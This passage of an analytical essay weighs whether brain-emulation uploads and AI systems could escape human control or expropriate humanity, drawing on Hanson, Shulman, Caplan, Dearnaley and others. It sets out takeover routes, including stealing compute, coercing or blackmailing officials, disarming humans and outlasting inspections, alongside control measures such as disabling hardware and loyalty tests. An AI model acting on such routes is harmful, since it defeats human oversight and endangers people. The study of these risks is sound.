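In 2008 Hanson asked whether Shulman had ever watched twins fight. Hanson's later blog post, *Shulman On Superorgs*, gives more detailed reasons for doubting that copies would form such large, united groups.

He argues that small groups usually share values more closely than large ones. A company can expect more loyalty than a nation can, for example. Even people with the same aims may coordinate badly for other reasons. It may also be impossible to store an upload's values separately and keep them fixed while the rest of the mind adapts to different work.

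The difficulty of combining what separate copies have learned would also hold back a superorganism built from one saved state. It could send out an upload that was fairly good at both surgery and law, but separate specialists would be better. Hanson also thinks evolution has already strongly favored humans who are loyal to their teams, so making them even more loyal might reduce their mental agility.

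Hanson prefers property rights and contracts. Before copying herself, an upload could agree that the copy would start with certain resources and that its life would end if it could no longer pay for its hardware. Farmers have long faced a similar risk of starving if they couldn't get enough food from their land. Uploads would need property rights anyway to protect themselves from unrelated uploads, so applying the same rules to copies of one person would take little extra effort. Hanson accepts that all the workers in one trade might be copies of the same highly trained upload and that they would cooperate a bit better, but he sees no reason for this to produce a group the size of a civilisation.

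Shulman had already questioned the contracts in a 2008 post. He imagines millions of programmers copied from a woman called Alice. A new programming language makes their skills less valuable, and copies of Bob, who know the language, can do the work more cheaply. The data centre's owner prepares to evict the Alices, which would kill them. If they resist, owners can't rely on their property rights. But if millions of uploads are obedient enough to accept eviction, Shulman argues, a government could also control enough uploads to take over the world.

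Hanson answers that accepting the end of an agreed contract requires much less loyalty than devoting one's life to a superorganism. The difference is real, but a million close copies who lose their livelihoods together would be better able to resist than one bankrupt farmer.

Hanson's doubts about loyalty apply mainly to copies that live long enough to develop different interests. A worker who exists for only an hour needs to stay loyal only that long. A superorganism would therefore be most united when its work was split into many short, separate tasks. Long research projects would be riskier, because the researchers would need to keep learning, and their managers would have to test each new saved state for changes in loyalty as well as ability.

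### Slow computers, early scans and stolen processing time

Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, concluded that the danger from uploads probably depends on the order in which earlier research succeeds. Broadly, they think uploads would be safer if they arrived sooner, because computers would still be slower and the effects would be more gradual.

Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, shows how much it might matter whether computing, scanning or neuroscience is ready last. He generated 100,000 possible futures by varying assumptions about all three, then estimated how many uploads a million dollars could run when the first one became possible. If computing power came last, a million dollars could run at most one upload, and as little as a thousandth of one. A billion dollars could then run between one and a thousand. A rival a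 year behind would still have time to catch up while the leader waited for prices to fall.

When scanning or neuroscience came last, a million dollars could often run many uploads, though usually fewer than a thousand. At a thousand per million dollars, a billion-dollar project could start with a million uploads, enough for the sudden research boom that Shulman describes. In a quarter of these cases, a million dollars could run billions of uploads or more. Sandberg questions how seriously to take such extreme results.

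The order would also affect how much warning people had. If computers were the bottleneck, researchers could run smaller animal brains for years before they had enough computing power to run a human one. A breakthrough in neuroscience might instead come after a long period without visible progress, when governments had stopped paying attention.

Computing power came last in 56 percent of the successful cases, neuroscience in 35 percent and scanning in 8 percent. But with older data on computing costs, computing came last in 32 percent and neuroscience in 51 percent. The model is also built largely on Sandberg's own guesses, so it is more useful for showing what each order would mean than for predicting which will occur. Experts surveyed by Caviola and Saad also suggested that uploads would come only in the distant future or after human-level AI. If so, the gentle transition is less likely,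 because computers will have had much longer to improve.

Eckersley and Sandberg also suggest that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, because more uploads could then exist at the start. They consider this conclusion weaker and more dependent on the scenario. It makes some sense if the scans come from many different people, because the first uploads could then have different skills and loyalties once somebody worked out how to run them. If scanning came last, the first project might have only a few brains and make many copies of them, which would make it easier for one superorganism to dominate.

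A larger first population would be no safer if one government owned all of it. Early scanning could also conflict with the advice to start on slow computers, because computers would keep getting faster while the scans were in storage.

Computer security may matter more than either kind of timing. If owners can protect their machines, a group of uploads must buy or rent hardware to grow, and a rival can bid for the same machines. If processing time is easy to steal, the group with the best hackers could expand without paying and then defend the stolen computers against everyone else. Eckersley and Sandberg expect uploads to be comparatively safe if computers are secure, and more likely to destabilise world politics if they aren't. *Link; Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, a discussion of their paper on a science-fiction forum, adds that a highly capable AI that wasn't an upload might find uploads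 fairly easy to hack or enslave. If such an AI comes first, security that stops human hackers may not stop it.

Security also affects whether researchers should publish their work. If the computers that run uploads are secure, Eckersley and Sandberg think openness would make the technology safer. Openness would certainly weaken the first project's advantage in Shulman's argument, because that project would no longer be the only one that knew how to make a cheap upload. If computers can't be secured, openness may be more dangerous, since anyone who stole enough processing time could run the published software. Eckersley and Sandberg tentatively favour open research because they see some reasons to think computers can be made secure.

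## Would the limits on each side keep rivals safe from one another?

Leads, treaties and secure computers matter less if the other side is harmless anyway. An upload might seem harmless to humans because it has no hands and somebody else may control its electricity. Humans might seem just as harmless to an upload running at 1,000 times human speed, since an hour-long human meeting would last about six subjective weeks. This is containment by limitation, in which a rival is harmless only because of its present limits, such as slowness, small numbers, dependence or lack of skill, and not because of law, force or shared values.

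A limit of this kind keeps others safe only if the rival can't remove it, or removes it more slowly than others can respond. For a limit that the rival can remove, the condition is

R > D + A

R is the calendar time the rival needs to remove the limit. D is the time before others notice, and A is the time they then need to agree on a response and carry it out. Suppose a group of uploads needs two years to build its own power stations, and a government notices after six months and takes another year to respond. The government finishes with six months to spare, but it would be six months late if the uploads needed only one year.

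Somebody else may remove the rival's limit, so R has to allow for outside help. People who notice the danger may also be unwilling to act, in which case a short A on paper gives no protection.

### Uploads that depend on biological humans

At first, biological humans would own the data centres, run the power stations and replace the broken chips, so they could stop an upload revolt by cutting off the electricity. This is a strong limit, because uploads couldn't make replacement electrical equipment just by thinking faster.

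Robots would gradually remove it. Going from one million robots to 500 million takes nine doublings. At the machine-shop doubling times described earlier, two to ten months, that would take between 18 months and seven and a half years. Robot factories on that scale would be easy to see, so D should be short.

But uploads might not have to wait for robots, because they could pay or force people to work for them. In the debate collected by Hanson and Yudkowsky, Shulman imagines uploads directing humans who wear cameras, microphones and remote-controlled bombs. He also suggests that a project could secretly approach a few dozen billionaires and chief executives who control server farms, and promise them "the Moon" or blackmail them. Uploads could therefore depend on human labour without needing any particular person's consent.

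People would also become less willing to use the off switch. A country that shut down its uploads in the first month would lose little. If it waited until uploads were running its banks, hospitals and power grid, a shutdown could do as much harm as the revolt it was meant to stop. So this limit probably passes the test early on, then weakens over a few years with no single event to make people act.

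Owners could add controls while they still had the advantage. Hanson, in the same debate, suggested hardware that lets an owner track and disable an upload's body when it is due for repossession. Owners could also choose uploads that didn't revolt in simulated tests, and make it harder for copies facing obsolescence to rebel together by separating them and replacing them slowly. Shulman accepted that such methods could work. But they are a form of force, and someone would have to maintain them against uploads who have far more time to look for weaknesses.

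How owners treated uploads would affect how hard the uploads tried to escape. Caplan argues that terror is an effective way to motivate workers who can't quit, even for complex tasks, and cites the scientists who built Stalin's nuclear weapons. Hanson replies that threats of pain seem useful only for the most routine and physical work, and that nobody gets the best from highly productive people by torturing them. If owners followed Caplan's reasoning, their uploads would have strong reason to end their dependence on humans.

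### Biological humans who are slow and few

Uploads might leave biological humans alone because humans couldn't do much to harm them. If humans spent five years preparing an attack, uploads at 1,000 times human speed would have 5,000 subjective years to notice.

Humans could try to overcome their slowness by uploading themselves, building their own AI or siding with one group of uploads against another, but each of these takes time. Scanning a person might take two to four months, or at least 160 subjective years for the uploads. So human slowness probably passes the test, provided that some uploads watch the outside world.

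Nuclear weapons are one large exception, because humans already have them and don't need to think quickly to launch them. Hanson expects uploads to gather in a few very dense cities and leave the rest of Earth to humans, at least for a while (MIT IDE gives his summary). Those cities would be easy targets. As long as humans kept nuclear weapons, uploads would depend on deterrence or human restraint, since human slowness would offer little protection.

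Human weakness also protects only the uploads. Humans who can't fight back give uploads no reason to attack in self-defence, but they also can't stop uploads from taking their land. And if humans could easily catch up by uploading, the existing uploads would have a reason to prevent it. In the exchange with Hanson and Yudkowsky, Shulman says that most groups powerful enough to abuse everyone else would probably begin by disarming them, and would kill only as needed to stop them from developing similar capabilities. Uploads that did this would be keeping humans weak by force.

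### AI systems that lack some ability

Both uploads and biological humans might tolerate another AI because it lacked some ability it would need to act alone. For example, it might write excellent code but fail whenever it had to work out the rules of an unfamiliar situation.

The ARC-AGI-3 test measures something close to that weakness. It consists of small game-like environments without instructions, so a player has to discover the rules and the goal by trial and error. Humans can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best AI model scored 0.5 percent. By September, the foundation's best like-for-like score was 62.7 percent.

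A government that had treated the March result as a safety margin would have lost most of it by September, with only about six months to notice and respond. This shows how quickly a gap that looks enormous can close. But the test is only a set of games, and a high score doesn't show that a model could run a company or plan an attack.

It also shows why R has to allow for help. Companies improved the AI systems to sell a better product, so the systems didn't have to rebel or redesign themselves. Anyone relying on an AI's lack of skill therefore has to watch its developers too, and may not learn of an improvement until after it has happened.

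Fast uploads could monitor AI systems more easily. At 1,000 times human speed, they would experience six months as 500 years, long enough to study each new model in great detail. But they would still need the authority to stop the next one, and the AI systems might be just as fast. If AI arrives before uploads, AI systems could instead be the ones tolerating a few uploads, because each upload needs so much hardware and is so hard to improve.

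### A small risk in every generation

Even if uploads had no present reason to attack biological humans, they would have a lot of time to find one. Caplan points out in his exchange with Hanson that uploads would live through millennia in one human year. He calculates that if each generation of uploads had a 0.5 percent chance of expropriating humanity, the chance would be around 40 percent per human year.

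His numbers imply about 100 generations a year, or one every ten subjective years at 1,000 times human speed. With a more familiar generation of 25 years, each calendar year holds 40 generations. If the risk in each is p, the chance of at least one such conflict during the year is

1 − (1 − p)^40

A 1 percent risk per generation therefore becomes a 33 percent risk per year. The table gives results for other risks and longer periods.

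| Risk per upload generation | In one year | In ten years | In an 80-year human lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.4% | 4% | 27% |
| 0.1% | 4% | 33% | 96% |
| 0.5% | 18% | 87% | Nearly 100% |
| 1% | 33% | 98% | Nearly 100% |

The formula assumes that the risk in each generation is independent of what happened in earlier ones, which is unlikely. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that the first uploads are people who would never attack humans, and a 10 percent chance that they are people with a 10 percent risk of attacking in each generation. The risk in the first generation is still 1 percent, but the risk over the year's forty generations is just under 10 percent instead of 33 percent, and it never rises above 10 percent in later years. Each peaceful generation makes it more likely that the uploads are the harmless kind.

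The risk may not stay constant either. If it started at 1 percent and halved in each generation, as courts and habits of cooperation became established, the total risk would be only about 2 percent, even over unlimited time. Caplan instead expects group conflict to become more likely. In *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, he says that within a few generations uploads would develop a separate identity and social network. They would also greatly outnumber the humans, who would own most of the wealth and contribute nothing to the economy.

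Another doubtful assumption is that uploads have generations like ours. In the scenario MIT IDE describes, most uploads are copies that last a few hours, and those that continue have careers of about a subjective century. If a generation ends only when such a career does, there are ten generations a year, and a 1 percent risk in each becomes about 10 percent a year. Copies made from the same saved state might hardly change their attitude to humans. The owners' choice of people to scan would then matter more than the number of generations. Caplan himself thinks biological humans would stay in charge if the uploads were psychologically like robots, and he expects people to select robot-like humans for scanning.

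His point about time is serious, though his percentages are not a forecast. Laws and property would have to last for a thousand subjective years in every calendar year. Human institutions have a mixed record over such periods. Some Oxford colleges have kept endowments for more than 700 years, but many English monasteries lost land they had held for centuries when Henry VIII took it in the 1530s.

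Hanson replies to Caplan that he offered only a "reasonable hope" that ordinary humans could live as retirees in the new world. He thinks the age of uploads might last a year or two, and that he can say little about what would happen to humans after that.

### Hanson's case for peace

Hanson's hope depends mostly on uploads and humans using the same or closely connected legal, financial and political systems, because an attack on human property could then damage the uploads' property too. Many uploads would also have friends and relatives among ordinary humans.

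In his 1994 essay, Hanson compares an upload revolt to short people rising up and killing all the tall people. Short people don't do this because some of their best friends are tall, and because blond people might be the next victims. He also asks why our children don't take over and refuse to pay for our pensions. Violence is more common between groups that live apart, such as neighbouring nations, or between slaves and their masters. He therefore wants uploads to live and work among humans, and warns against banishing them to space or treating them as property.

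This fits badly with Hanson's later picture of uploads crowded into their own cities. Fast uploads would also face long waits in any conversation with humans, which would separate the two groups further. By his own reasoning, these conditions make violence more likely. Uploads could integrate much better if they ran at close to human speed.

Uploads may have a better reason to respect human property, which is that they expect to retire. Retired uploads on slow hardware, like biological humans, would be unproductive and dependent on the courts. If a court let fast workers rob slow humans, anyone who planned to retire would have reason to fear the same treatment. Copies that end after a few hours would have less reason to worry, unless they cared about what happened to the other copies.

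Keeping humans alive might also cost uploads very little. Hanson argues in *Seek Peace, Not Values* that modest savings now and secure property rights later could keep many of a person's descendants alive, even among much richer neighbours. If feeding and housing every biological human took 1 percent of world output at the start, the same spending would take about a thousandth of a percent after the economy had doubled ten times.

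But biological humans might own far more than they needed to live on. Caplan (Econlib, 2016) compares them to foragers and subsistence farmers who own 90 percent of the industrial world's housing and financial assets, and who he says would be "fabulously wealthy and ultimately in charge". The industrial world seems unlikely to have left so much in their hands for long. Humans might be safer owning a small part of a vast economy than owning most of it.

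### When a person's work no longer pays for his upkeep

Shulman objects, in the exchange with Hanson and Yudkowsky, that self-interest would no longer protect humans. A ruthless group usually has some reason not to destroy a weaker one, because it can trade with the weaker group's members or tax them. That reason would disappear once human labour was worth less than it cost to keep humans alive. The stronger group might then have better uses for the land and materials humans lived on, though altruism might still protect them.

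The economic theory of comparative advantage doesn't solve this problem. Two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything, because each can specialise in what it does relatively well. But the weaker party won't necessarily earn enough to live on, and the theory assumes that the stronger one can't simply take what it wants.

Land use suggests when uploads might gain by taking resources from humans. Feeding one person takes roughly 2,000 square metres of cropland. A solar farm of that size could supply an average of 20 kilowatts, enough to run a thousand uploads at human speed if they were as efficient as human brains. On today's H100 chips, it would supply only about 3 percent of the power needed for one. So uploads would have little reason to want human farmland at first, but might have a strong reason once they became more efficient.

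Shulman also disputes that rich minorities are safe. He says that most genocides of the previous hundred years involved murdering an unusually prosperous group and seizing its property. The killings of Armenians, Jews and Tutsi fit this at least in part, but many victims of other genocides, such as Roma in Europe and Maya in Guatemala, were poor. We also can't infer from his claim how often prosperous minorities are attacked, because it leaves out those that lived in peace. Still, the cases that fit show that wealth without political power can be dangerous.

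A peaceful redistribution might be nearly as bad for humans. If uploads vastly outnumbered humans and divided all wealth equally, Shulman thinks each human's share would be too small to live on. Even uploads who wanted to treat everyone justly might conclude that humans owned too much. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) discusses digital minds that might have much stronger claims to resources and influence than any human has.

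Hanson thought Shulman was too ready to assume a war. He noted that wars are rare and becoming rarer. James Miller replied that war is rare mainly because it is no longer profitable, and that more than a third of Yanomamö men in the Amazon die in warfare. Uploads might also have less to lose from war than we do. Hanson noted in 1994 that soldiers with recent backups needn't fear death. He regarded this as just another form of cheaper labour, which doesn't show whether attack or defence would be easier.

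Shulman's point about evicting copied programmers also applies to human wealth, which would be safe only if uploads accepted deletion when they couldn't pay. But rulers could use such obedient uploads to seize power. In Hanson and Yudkowsky, Hanson answers that people with ordinary personalities have often accepted starvation and vast inequality, mostly without totalitarian rule. He adds that lenders could give obsolete uploads less reason to rebel by promising them a permanent retirement at slow speed.

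Retirement seems a better solution than obedience, if somebody enforces the promise. But neither addresses Shulman's point that uploads, who need property rights to deal with each other, could protect those rights among themselves while denying them to humans. European settlers in North America had courts and land titles among themselves and still took the land of the people who already lived there. Hanson's case is therefore strongest while human work is still valuable or while uploads can't easily tell which owners are safe to rob.

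The legal scholar Peter Salib makes a similar proposal for AI in general. In episode 44 of the podcast *AXRP* (2025), he argues that AIs would be less likely to attack humanity if they could make contracts, hold property and sue people, because they would then have something to lose. The proposal would work best while humans still had something to offer in return, so it faces Shulman's objection too.

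### Ethics between near equals

Roger Dearnaley, who writes about AI alignment, doubts that law made for ordinary humans would work at all once some uploads became far more capable than others. In *3. Uploading*, he objects to the idea that uploads would be safe because they have human values, since Stalin had human values too. He argues that people mostly care about themselves and those they love, and that societies keep them civil with police, courts and locks.

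These arrangements work because nobody is vastly more capable than everyone else. A burglar is about as clever as the detective looking for him, and even a dictator needs many people to carry out his orders. An enhanced upload might outwit any human court, and could staff its own police force with copies of itself. Dearnaley expects the most capable uploads to take advantage of the others, so most uploads would be at risk as well as biological humans.

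He concludes that uploads and humans whose IQs differed by more than a factor of two or three could share a society only under a legal system run by a trustworthy AI at least twice as smart as the smartest upload. The exact ratios mean little, because IQ ranks people against each other and a score of 200 doesn't mean twice the intelligence of 100. Law can sometimes restrain large inequalities of power today, such as that between a state and a citizen, but partly because officials can refuse orders and citizens can combine against the state. Officials would be less likely to refuse if they were copies of one loyal upload, and citizens would find it harder to organize against a state run by uploads that think much faster than they do.

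One commenter on the essay suggests that society could switch off troublesome uploads or copy them less often. Dearnaley argues that even a few very disaffected people with technical skills can endanger an advanced society, because sabotage becomes more destructive as technology improves. That danger would give the powerful a reason to treat others decently, but it protects biological humans less, since uploads might learn to guard against any sabotage humans could carry out.

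### Why uploads may be a passing stage

All these arguments depend on uploads staying much as they are long enough to develop a stable relationship with humans. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Shulman, Anna Salamon says that whole brain emulation "is not a stable state". If human researchers can design a general AI, uploaded ones can do it sooner. A group of copies might also seize power, or competition might gradually replace uploads' human values with whatever made them more productive.

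She lists four states that she considers stable: totalitarian rule, human extinction, a controlled intelligence explosion, and an uncontrolled one. She also mentions that uploads might permanently stop AI research. This is the main way a society of uploads could last, but it would require every group capable of building the AI to refrain from doing so for thousands of subjective years.

Salamon thinks uploads would probably improve the chances of a good outcome despite the instability, although she is unsure. The United States was about four years ahead in building the atomic bomb. With a similar lead and a speedup of 1,000, a project would have 4,000 subjective years to work on making AI safe. Uploads might also keep up with AI development more easily, because they would speed up whenever computers did.

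Her argument affects the three pairs differently. Biological humans might only need the uploads to depend on them until a safe AI arrived, which could be a year or two if Hanson is right about the length of the upload era. But each year would give the uploads a thousand subjective years to build an unsafe AI, and any limit on AI systems would have to hold throughout that time.

### What could replace limits

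Since most of these limits would erode, safety would depend on safeguards that someone deliberately maintains. Dearnaley says society would have to forbid uploads' digital advantages, attach costs to them or supervise their use. He would allow one or two of the most harmless advantages, such as backups.

A speed cap is the simplest way to give human institutions time to respond. At ten times human speed, a 25-year generation lasts two and a half calendar years, so a 1 percent risk per generation comes to 0.4 percent a year, compared with 33 percent at a thousand times human speed. Inspectors would find the cap hard to check from outside, because a data centre running one upload at 200 times human speed uses about as much computing power as one running 200 at ordinary speed. They would have to examine the software or limit each owner's total computing power. Limiting computing power is easier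 and would also limit the number of copies. Either method would require cooperation from every country with enough advanced chips, because a country that cheated could gain centuries of thinking time in a few months.

Inspection treaties would have to make D shorter than the time a cheater needs. If a secret group could break free in six months, annual inspections would be too infrequent. The joint teams of copies that Shulman proposes could watch continuously and keep pace with the uploads they were inspecting. Biological humans would have to trust uploads to represent them on those teams, and would need a way to check those uploads' loyalty. They would also need to agree on a response in advance, such as automatically cutting a violator's electricity, because a debate in a human parliament might last centuries in the uploads' subjective time.

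Open technology could keep upload projects close together by letting rivals adopt each improvement. Eckersley and Sandberg argued that this would require secure computers, and rivals would also need enough hardware to use what they learned. Publishing an upload's design would do little for a country without data centres. It would do even less for a farmer who wants to keep his land, unless some uploads were willing to defend him.

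Offering uploading to everyone would address the division between humans and uploads more directly. This would require affordable scans, a great deal of hardware and, as long as scanning destroyed the brain, people willing to accept that. Running eight billion uploads on today's chips would take about 1,600 times the world's current electricity supply. Shulman says in Hanson and Yudkowsky that almost all humans would lack the skills to compete with the best uploads for work, so even with a free upload, each person would need a lasting income or a guaranteed share of hardware.

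Political rights would have to change as well, because anyone who could make a million copies could otherwise win an election. In *3. Uploading*, Dearnaley proposes giving each original biological person one vote, shared among all of that person's copies. People who chose not to upload could then keep their share of political power. Somebody would have to keep an honest register of which person each copy descended from, and the uploads would have to keep accepting the rule even though they did nearly all the work and thinking.
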